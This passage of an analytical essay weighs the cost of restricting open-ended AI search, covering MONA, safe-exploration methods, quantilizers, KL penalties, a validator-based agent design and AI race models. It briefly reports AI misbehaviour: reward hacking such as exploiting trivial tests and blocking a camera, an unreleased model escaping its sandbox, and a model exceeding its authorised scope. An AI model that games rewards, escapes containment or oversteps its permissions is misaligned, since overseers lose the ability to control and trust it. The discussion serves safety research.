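None of the three tasks contains a good strategy that people can't understand. The extra reward that ordinary training found came from trivial tests in one task, hidden nationality in another and a blocked camera in the third, and an agent was better for missing it. The experiments could therefore show a benefit from MONA but not a loss of discoveries. Lindner told Filan that the tradeoff doesn't really appear in the paper yet, because MONA earns less of the measured reward but does better at what the designers wanted. He thinks it could even help present systems, partly because early approval guides an agent toward good first steps that it might take a long time to find by itself.

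Filan proposed an experiment that could measure the loss. Researchers would use MONA to train a program like AlphaGo, overseen by a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, who is good but much weaker than a professional. Lindner called this a great proposal, though not one DeepMind should spend heavily on, and both thought outside researchers could do it.

For a fair comparison, the researchers would train a second program with the same network and computing time, but reward it only for winning. The gap between the MONA program and its amateur-level overseer would show how far an agent can surpass the judge that trains it, while the gap between the two programs would be the discovery cost. With a horizon of one move, the MONA program could do little more than choose the move its overseer rated highest, so the researchers would also need to try longer horizons. They could also let the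 overseer look ten moves ahead, as Filan suggests, or replace it with stronger ones, to see whether the discovery cost shrinks as judgement improves.

Experiments in Go can measure only the discovery cost, because the reward is exact and leaves nothing to hack. A version of the camera task could measure both the discovery cost and the safety benefit if it included a legitimate shortcut that looked as pointless to the overseer as blocking the camera does. Researchers would count how often agents found the shortcut and the cheat at each horizon. Suppose the shortcut takes 5 steps to produce a reward and the cheat takes 8. With a horizon of 5 to 7 steps, agents should then find the shortcut but not the cheat. If the shortcut took 8 steps and the cheat 5, any horizon long enough for agents to find the shortcut would also reward the cheat.

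## Whether the tradeoff can be tuned

A developer can adjust the horizon $M$ in the MONA experiments, and other restrictions have similar settings. Whether any value gains a lot of safety for a small loss of discovery depends on whether the restriction delays discoveries outside the approved region or rules them out. The developer can accept a delay in exchange for safety, but waiting doesn't recover a discovery that the restriction rules out.

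### Delay and exclusion

Suppose ten designs stand in a row, with these values:

$$3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 4,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 5,\ 8,\ 9$$

Suppose a search starts at the left of a row of designs and can move only to a neighbouring design. Judges approve any design worth 3 or more. They approve the first four, the best of which is worth 5, but reject the fifth, so the search can't get past it even with more computing time. If the developer lets the search cross three rejected designs in a sandbox, it reaches the eighth, which the judges approve, and goes on to one worth 9.

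In this example, the search gains nothing from being allowed to cross one or two disapproved designs, but it gets the full benefit once it can cross three. Lowering the approval threshold from 3 to 2 doesn't help, because the sixth design is worth only 1. A developer who tested only these smaller changes would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the restriction wasn't limiting discovery.

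A selection bias can turn the exclusion into a delay. If the program lets the search into a disapproved design 10% of the time and otherwise sends it back to the approved region, the chance of crossing all three is $0.1^3$, so the search needs about 1,000 attempts on average. At 1%, it needs about a million. Nothing is off limits in either case, but a million attempts may be more than anyone is willing to fund.

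### What a cautious search can reach

The judges in this example look at a design after the search has produced it, but sometimes even one bad trial is too many. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can hurt the patient. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the option $x$ with the highest value $f(x)$ while trying only options that it can certify in advance to have a value of at least $h$. It starts with at least one option known to be safe and assumes that values change by no more than $L$ per unit of distance between options.

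Once the algorithm knows the values in its safe set $S$ to within an error $\varepsilon$, it can extend the set to

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x:\ f(x')-\varepsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\}$$

where $d(x',x)$ is the distance between two options. An untested option joins the set if some known option is good enough, and close enough, that even the steepest possible fall between them would stay above the threshold. The algorithm tries the new options, learns their values and applies the rule again. The reachable safe set is everything it can certify by repeating this step indefinitely.

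Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same error can certify anything outside the reachable set, the largest set that a search can reach from its safe starting point. They therefore prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best option in the reachable set, which may not be the best overall. Caution thus slows the search within that set and rules out everything beyond it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also measures success against the reachable set.

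SafeOpt does badly on the ten designs. Their values jump by 3 in two places, so $L$ must be at least 3. Even with no measurement error, a search starting from the first design can guarantee a value of only $3-3=0$ for the second. That is below the threshold of 3, so the search never tries the second design, although it is worth 4. A search starting from the right-hand end, where the design is worth 9, can certify the eighth and ninth designs. The starting point matters more here than any setting. Sheth and colleagues list SafeOpt among the ways to keep an open-ended search close to behaviour known to be safe, so the same limit applies to that proposal.

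More information can enlarge the reachable set without lowering the safety standard. SafeOpt sees the result of a trial only after it ends. But a robot usually takes some time to fail, so an operator who is watching can step in. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) automates this. It first learns from which positions a backup controller can rescue the robot. It then tries settings from anywhere, including ones it can't certify as safe, and switches to the backup if the robot gets close to the edge of the area where rescue is possible.

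GoSafe was tested on a pole that a motor balances by turning an arm. For the first 20 trials it behaved exactly like SafeOpt and stayed in its original safe region. It spent the next 100 trials learning where the backup worked, and then searched more widely. Most of the wider-ranging trials ended early because the backup had to take over, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A competing method that tolerates failures found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

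GoSafe thus reached a region that would otherwise have been excluded, but only after more than 100 trials. The gain was small in this case, and the guarantee holds only if the best controller never takes the robot outside the area from which the backup can rescue it. The method also works only if the danger becomes visible while there is still time to stop it, which is not the case when someone reads a recipe for a poison.

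### Paying for exploration out of a budget

A developer has more freedom when a bad trial costs a limited amount that later successes can make good. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the existing website, $I_s$ the option chosen in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the share of revenue the company is willing to lose. The constraint is

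$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

The learner satisfies it by keeping a budget. If $\mu_0$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, each round with the existing website adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a version that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so the learner needs nine rounds with the existing website for each trial of the worst possible alternative. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, it needs 99. The learner tries the most promising option whenever a cautious estimate shows that the budget is large enough, and otherwise shows visitors the existing website.

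Wu and colleagues measure the cost as regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With $n$ rounds, $K$ alternatives and a factor $L$ that grows only logarithmically with $n$, they prove that the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

The first term also applies to a learner without the constraint. The guarantee adds the second term, which hardly grows with time. For example, with four alternatives and $L$ held at 10 for simplicity, the two terms are about 632 and 800 after 10,000 rounds, and about 6,325 and 800 after a million, ignoring constant factors. Wu and colleagues also show that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

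A developer would want a setting like $\alpha$. Halving it doubles the extra loss but keeps every option available. The tuning is smooth because the learner can recover from any single failure and try again. But the constraint applies to a running total, so it sets no separate limit on the harm one trial can do. A month of good sales can offset a bad day on a website, but later successes can't undo the release of a pathogen.

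The learner also loses less reward to the constraint when the existing option is nearly the best and the others are clearly worse, because it soon stops trying them. It loses more when an adversary can choose the rewards. The factor $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the guarantee is then squared, which raises it from 20 to 400 in the website example. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid the squared factor.

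A stricter version of the problem limits each choice instead of the total. Sanae Amani, Mahnoosh Alizadeh and Christos Thrampoulidis studied it in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), for cases where reward and risk are both linear functions of the action. Their regret bound depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the best safe action and the safety limit. Over $T$ rounds, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ when the gap is positive and as $T^{2/3}$ when there is no gap. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000. The learner has to estimate where the limit is, so it takes longer to safely approach an action that lies right on it.

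### A cap that applies to every surprise

All these methods need a way to measure how bad an option is. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, proposed a restriction that doesn't need one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may well choose an extreme one. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what careful traders do. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks an action from it at random.

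A short calculation shows what this guarantees. Let $P$ be the trusted distribution and $T$ the set of top-ranked actions, so that $P(T)=q$. The quantilizer chooses an action in $T$ with $1/q$ times its trusted probability, and never chooses one outside $T$. For any event $E$, the probability under the quantilizer is therefore

$$Q(E)=\frac{P(E\cap T)}{q}\ \le\ \frac{P(E)}{q}$$

With $q=0.01$, no event can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A disaster that careful traders would cause once in a million decisions has a probability of at most one in 10,000, and nobody has to specify what the disaster is. But the same cap applies to a breakthrough that careful traders would achieve equally rarely.

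Adjusting $q$ cannot favour one over the other. Suppose the breakthrough is worth $B$, the disaster costs $D$, both have a trusted probability $p$, and both score highly enough to be in the top fraction. Their combined expected value is

$$\frac{p}{q}\,(B-D)$$

Changing $q$ makes this number larger or smaller but never changes its sign, as long as both events stay in the top fraction. A gamble that is bad at one setting is therefore bad at all of them, and the developer can reduce its size but not make it favorable. Over 1,000 decisions with $q=0.01$, the chance of at least one disaster and the chance of at least one breakthrough could each reach about 9.5%.

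The score could separate a good surprise from a disaster if it ranked the disaster low enough to fall outside the top fraction, but then the protection comes from information about harm that the developer already has. Distinguishing good surprises from bad ones requires information about the actions or their consequences, which the setting alone doesn't provide.

The cap also depends on the trusted distribution being accurate. If an imitation of a careful trader assigns a probability of 0.001 to an action the real trader would never take, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could take that action one time in ten.

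The guarantee weakens further when a system builds on its own results. If each round's output becomes the trusted distribution for the next, the factors multiply. With $q=0.01$, the cap after three rounds is $100^3$, or one million, so an event that started with a probability of one in a million could become certain. An open-ended search builds on its results in much the same way, so a limit on each round guarantees little in the long run unless the trusted distribution stays fixed.

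### Penalties in language-model training

A penalty for leaving a reference policy sets a similar cap. If the training reward is $r(a)$ and the penalty's coefficient is $\beta$, the policy with the best total score is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, and so no action can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. That factor is about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Halving the coefficient therefore loosens the cap far more than halving $\alpha$ does in the website example. Like $q$, the coefficient can't separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

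In 2025, developers who used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning disagreed about whether to keep this penalty. *DAPO*, by Qiying Yu and colleagues, left it out, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Their model did well on competition mathematics, but they changed several things at once and didn't test this change separately. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1*, by Jujie He and colleagues, compared training with and without the penalty. In a later stage of training, the penalty pulled the model back toward its reference, and the model's mathematics scores nearly stopped improving.

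Training without a penalty has its own risks. Yu and colleagues saw early versions of their training collapse into nearly identical answers to the same question. They responded by letting unlikely words gain probability faster, rather than by adding a penalty. In *ProRL*, another 2025 paper, a team at Nvidia argued for keeping the penalty. They said the case for removing it came mostly from models at an early stage of training, and that for a model that could already reason, the penalty kept training stable and helped the model continue exploring.

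The Nvidia team also found that a fixed reference eventually holds a model back, because the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. They occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, which allowed training to continue for more than 2,000 steps while the model kept improving.

These results concern reasoning problems, mostly with answers that a program can check, and the teams judged the penalty by test scores. They provide evidence about exploration and stability but little about safety. The formula suggests that resetting the reference could weaken the safety benefit. With $\beta=0.2$, each stage of training can multiply an action's probability by 148, so three stages can multiply it by about 3.3 million. A model whose reference is reset stays close to its recent version but may end up far from the model that people originally trusted. Developers who want the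 safety benefit would need to examine each new reference before adopting it.

### Free search, later approval

The approaches that look most promising add such information or move approval to a different stage. The simplest is to let a search run freely in a sandbox and ask for approval only before release. In the row of ten designs, the search could cross the three bad ones, and the judges would see only the design worth 9. This avoids the exclusion if the sandbox contains the search and the judges can assess a finished artifact.

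Moving approval also makes fast searches possible. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve code and needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, human approval would have taken about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. FunSearch could go faster because a program scored the results.

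However, a larger search gives reviewers more chances to make a mistake. If they examine 10,000 finished artifacts, of which 1% are harmful, and miss 2% of the harmful ones, they will approve two harmful artifacts. In a search ten times the size, they would approve 20. Sheth and colleagues suggest using monitors that are cheap to run to screen everything and send the worrying cases to more capable reviewers. If the monitors sent on 5% of the artifacts, people would read 500 instead of 10,000, but they would never see the harmful ones the monitors missed.

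Releasing an artifact to a small group first can catch some of these mistakes. If an artifact harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 100 users has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a trial with 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Such trials work best for harms that affect one user at a time and show up quickly. They give little protection against an artifact that can copy itself or a method that a single malicious user could pass on.

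### Limits on novelty

People can also control how fast a search changes, for example with the novelty budgets that Sheth and colleagues propose. Suppose a discovery lies 100 units from the starting point and the search can move at most 5 units per round. It needs at least 20 rounds, or at least 20 weeks if people spend a week studying the results of each round. Halving the budget doubles this minimum, so the tradeoff changes smoothly with the budget, as it does with $\alpha$ for the website.

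The smoothness of the tradeoff depends on what happens between rounds. If reviewers only study each result and the search then continues, the budget delays discoveries without excluding them. If reviewers must also approve each result before the search can build on it, the search can fail even when every move is as small as possible, as in the row of ten designs. A budget can also exclude a discovery by itself when no workable artifact lies within one permitted step, as with an engine that doesn't run with only half of its parts.

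Novelty budgets give reviewers time to learn, but reviewers still have to work out what is harmful. A budget based on differences in code would have let through the agent that stored its permissions. Sheth and colleagues suggest novelty budgets as a direction for research, and nobody appears to have measured how they affect discovery or harm in an open-ended search.

### Checking for harm instead of familiarity

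A verifier can screen out disasters while keeping most breakthroughs, which changing $q$ cannot do. In the quantilizer example, a disaster and a breakthrough each had a probability of up to one in 10,000. Suppose a check accepts 90% of breakthroughs and 1% of disasters. If both are at that limit, 90 breakthroughs will pass for every disaster, and a developer could accept a higher cap on both. Such a check is hard to find, because proof checkers and test suites detect a harm only if somebody has worked out how to express it as something to test.

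One recent design gives novelty and safety to different agents. Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory*, describes a group of three language-model agents. The first, called the Disrupter, makes unusual proposals. Its score for an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$U(a\mid s)=-\log P_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)$$

so it gets more credit the less likely a person would be to take that action. A quantilizer built on human behaviour would rarely take such actions. The second agent, the Validator, blocks unsafe commands before they run, and is not supposed to care whether a command is unusual. The third looks for relevant ideas in distant fields.

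Liu tested the group in a simulated space with two distant discoveries and danger zones across the routes to them. Liu ran each version 20 times, with 150 steps per run.

| Version | Runs that reached the harder target | Runs that reached the easier target | Unsafe actions carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 95% | 100% | 0 |
| No Validator | 25% | 25% | 28.6 |
| No Disrupter | 5% | 5% | 0 |
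| Safety instructions instead of a Validator | 75% | 75% | 10.1 |
| Debate among similar agents | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The debating agents stayed safe mostly because they proposed few unsafe actions, about 3 per run, and they rarely found anything. The full group proposed about 40 unsafe actions per run, and the Validator stopped them all. Removing the Validator made the group less safe and less successful, presumably because it kept running into the danger zones.

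These figures show that the design can work when the checker has the locations of the danger zones. Liu, the founder of psi.run and the paper's only author, created the space, the targets and the danger zones, and a human operator sets the boundaries before the search begins. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore almost built into the simulation. In a real search for new chemicals or software, most of the problem is working out where the danger zones are.

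Liu also reports a test outside the simulated space, using 50 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. In 1,000 runs, the group carried out no unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 4.8% of safe commands. When the same language model played all the roles, unsafe actions occurred in 2.1% of runs with one model and 4.5% with another, so the result depends on which models fill the roles as well as on separating them. If a discovery required 20 particular safe commands and the checker's mistakes were independent, a 4.8% blocking rate would let all 20 through at the first attempt only about 37% of the time.

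The design also adds restrictions over time. After a failure, the system writes a rule against repeating it, and later groups of agents inherit the rule until it is removed. The system removes a low-risk rule automatically if 100 trials in a separate sandbox cause no harm, but an action that does harm 1% of the time would pass that test 37% of the time. A person has to approve the removal of a high-risk rule, which is safer but leaves old prohibitions in place if nobody reviews them.

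### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues think no design can fully avoid the tradeoff. They claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, and call this tradeoff "structural rather than accidental". They define speed as the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty as how original the artifacts are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

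The paper asserts this claim and includes a diagram of the triangle, but it gives no derivation, model or experiment. The claim doesn't follow from the novelty condition either, which covers neither harm nor speed. The paper's one example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users and 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while its security fell behind. Either a tradeoff or carelessness could explain this. To tell which, someone would need to compare OpenClaw with a similar ecosystem that had spent more on security, and see whether that ecosystem grew more slowly or produced skills that were less original.

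Sheth and colleagues' claim of a tradeoff is too strong if read literally, since AlphaGo Zero was fast, original and harmless. Safety and discovery also improved together in the password experiments when the researchers restored the safety rules after each edit. Sheth and colleagues could answer that Go is harmless whatever a program does, and that they are concerned with systems whose artifacts have consequences. But that would mean the tradeoff comes from the setting rather than from open-endedness alone.

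A weaker claim is easier to defend: the three compete when they draw on the same limited supply of human attention. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviews, and an artifact takes two hours to check for each unit of novelty. If the team checks everything properly, the number of artifacts $v$ and their average novelty $m$ must satisfy

$$2\,v\,m\le 40$$

The team can approve 20 artifacts a week with a novelty of 1, or 5 with a novelty of 4. To exceed this limit, it has to check less carefully. At the limit, the team has to trade off quantity, novelty and careful checking, and Sheth and colleagues are right that developers should state openly which of the three they are giving up. They add that there is no standard way to record such decisions yet.

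A verifier or a better testing tool can raise the limit. If it cuts checking time to one hour per unit of novelty, the same team can approve 10 artifacts a week with a novelty of 4 without lowering its safety standard. Hiring a second team of the same size would have the same effect but cost more.

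## Whether restriction pushes competitors toward unsteered search

A developer can pay for more review time, but it can't decide how its rivals search. Critics of restriction use this to make an argument that should worry even people who care only about safety. If careful developers fall behind, the systems people end up using will come from less careful ones, and the restriction will have protected very few people. The argument has three steps:

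1. Restricting a search slows discovery.
2. Developers who discover less lose customers, staff and influence to those who discover more.
3. Rivals therefore drop their restrictions, or careful developers lose out to rivals who never had any.

Whether restriction slows discovery is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Go network trained on expert games fell behind the self-taught program within a day, but OMNI's agent learned more tasks because a language model steered it toward interesting ones. Whether slower developers lose ground is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much being first is worth. If we knew what each developer stands to gain and lose, we could deduce whether restriction pushes rivals toward unsteered search. Researchers still have to measure those gains and losses and check that real developers respond to them.

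### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories split a prize of 100 in proportion to their speed. An unrestricted laboratory has speed 1 and a restricted one has speed $s$. Each unrestricted laboratory also imposes an expected accident loss of 6 on itself and 6 on the other. The table gives one laboratory's result.

| Speed under restriction | This laboratory's choice | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
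|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Restrict | 50 | 38.4 |
| 0.8 | Do not restrict | 49.6 | 38 |
| 0.7 | Restrict | 50 | 35.2 |
| 0.7 | Do not restrict | 52.8 | 38 |

At a speed of 0.8, each laboratory does better by restricting, whatever its rival does, so both restrict and get 50. At 0.7, each does better by dropping the restriction, again whatever its rival does, so both drop it and get 38. Both would prefer 50, but neither can get there by changing only its own choice.

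A laboratory that drops the restriction gains a larger share of the prize, worth

$$\frac{100}{1+s}-50=\frac{50\,(1-s)}{1+s}$$

This gain equals the loss of 6 when $s$ is about 0.79. The gain is the same if the rival is already unrestricted, so in this example one laboratory's restriction does not push the other toward unsteered search. Each laboratory drops its restriction because of what it gives up by keeping it, whatever the other does.

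The switching point depends heavily on how much of the harm a laboratory bears itself. If a laboratory bore only 2 of the losses from its own accidents and outsiders bore the rest, it would drop any restriction that slowed it by more than about 8%. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a similar race, places the risk on the unsafe developer alone. Under that assumption, the switching point stays at 0.79, but two unrestricted laboratories get 44 each instead of 38.

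If the laboratories instead split the prize in proportion to the square of their speed, a small lead is worth more. An unrestricted laboratory facing a rival at 0.8 then gains 11 rather than 5.6, and both laboratories abandon a restriction they would have kept under the original rule. The example also assumes that speed stays constant. A steered search may start out faster than an unsteered one and later reach a limit, in which case the laboratories have no reason to drop the steering until late in the race.

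### Conditions for a race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how much safety to give up. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability $\sigma$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

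Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $\sigma e$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of $\varepsilon$. The two effects balance at

$$\sigma=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%, while halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely.

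The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu=2$, the risk is zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when each team knows both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore expect a race to the bottom when cutting corners helps more than skill does, rivals are hostile, and teams have information about capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can also reduce it. If the two-laboratory example is extended to ten laboratories with a speed of 0.7, each laboratory competes for a smaller share, so it gains at most 3.7 by dropping the restriction, which is less than the loss of 6.

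In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. A state whose performance is ahead by $d$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m d}}$$

Here $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and a 98% chance when $m$ is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Publishing everyone's capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, this openness increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive.

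Decisiveness is the part of these models most relevant to open-ended search. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when progress requires searching a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. If they are right, the pressure to drop human steering should be weaker in early, exploratory work than in a race to ship the next version of a known product. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in the rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to build a bomb. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so reduced uncertainty can't explain the whole change.

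But they also find that if either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. When enmity is 0.9 and both states have equal influence on the outcome, states that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level 55% as high as when only the winner can cause a disaster. Two developers running open-ended searches would probably be in this position, since either could have an accident before anyone had won.

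In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyse companies instead of states. They expect a race to the bottom when being first brings at least a moderate advantage and when markets, liability and regulation don't make companies pay for the harm they cause. They acknowledge that the advantage may not exist, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation and liability have raised the minimum level of safety they must meet.

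They also identify factors that help companies cooperate, including trust, small gains from cheating and limited losses for a company that cooperates when others don't. At a speed of 0.7 in the example, a laboratory that breaks an agreement to restrict gains only 2.8, while the one that keeps it loses 14.8. If the two race repeatedly, the cheat can also expect to lose 12 in each later round after the other stops cooperating. That should deter cheating, provided the other laboratory can detect it.

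People playing such games respond to each other more than the two-laboratory example would predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A restricted developer who falls behind may therefore be the first to abandon the restriction. But imitation can also spread caution if a leader is in a position to act cautiously first. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

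### What the laboratories did in 2026

Nobody appears to have documented a developer dropping human approval from an open-ended search because a rival had done so. The events of 2026 concern the training and release of large models in general, so they can show only how developers respond when caution slows them down.

In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a restriction for the reason the race argument predicts. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The day before, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had argued that democratic governments should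 set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

In July, researchers from several laboratories signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. The two-laboratory example is a prisoner's dilemma when the speed is 0.7.

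OpenAI then slowed down without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it later said this pause had a "real competitive cost". Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

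Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a wider slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not its rivals did the same. He thought limiting the rate of progress would require coordination among companies, partly with government support, and eventually among governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce.

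On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also argued that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

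These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no developer can risk slowing down alone. But they were short, and both companies asked for common rules. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Its proposal, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, relies on thresholds that laboratories would agree on among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance with the rules or what would happen to a laboratory that broke them.

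One of the measures comes fairly close to a restriction on open-ended search. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. This limits a loop in which each result helps build its successor. Suppose each generation takes 180 days and all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait then reduces speed to 0.93 of the unrestricted rate, and waits of 60 and 90 days reduce it to 0.75 and 0.67. With the switching point at 0.79, a laboratory would accept the 14-day wait on its own but would need a binding rule to accept the longer ones. These inputs are invented, and a real wait would slow progress less because other work continues. Still, the calculation suggests why a company might adopt a mild restriction voluntarily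 but ask for a law before accepting a severe one.

Competition law complicates voluntary agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that American antitrust law may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own raises little legal concern, because the relevant offence requires an agreement. Unilateral pauses therefore carry the least legal risk, but the race models suggest they are also the hardest to sustain.

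### Whether the slower developer loses ground

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the common objection that a slowdown in the United States would let China take the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it by training on the outputs of American models, copying efficiency gains that others have proven, and reading about promising techniques. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the gap might stay much the same.

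The article gives a less optimistic forecast for limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, which it says would use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. The estimates also apply to a leader whose followers are some distance behind. Two laboratories at the same level would have less to copy from each other, so either could lose its position more quickly by slowing down.

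A similar effect could reduce the competitive disadvantage of steering an open-ended search if rivals build on the artifacts that a careful developer publishes. But a rival could also take those artifacts and continue the search without human approval. The careful developer would then have paid for the early exploration, and its restriction would not apply to anything the rival built from the artifacts.

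Secrecy would reduce this copying but make agreements harder to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement among a few leading companies would leave out most of these programmes, although many may be too small to compete.

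### Rewards for being predictable

The race argument depends on customers mostly rewarding speed. Many also want products that do what they expect, which steered search may be better at providing. If buyers valued a restricted laboratory's products 13% more, a speed of 0.7 would be as competitive as 0.79, and the laboratory would have no reason to drop the restriction.

Buyers can also punish careless developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a race model much like the two-laboratory example, but adds a chance that an unsafe developer is found out, after which nobody adopts its products. At a speed of 0.7, a 5% chance of losing its whole share would be enough to stop a laboratory from abandoning restriction while its rival kept it. This requires buyers to be able to tell which developer is careful. Askell and colleagues doubt that most can,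 because even specialists struggle to measure how safe a complex model is.

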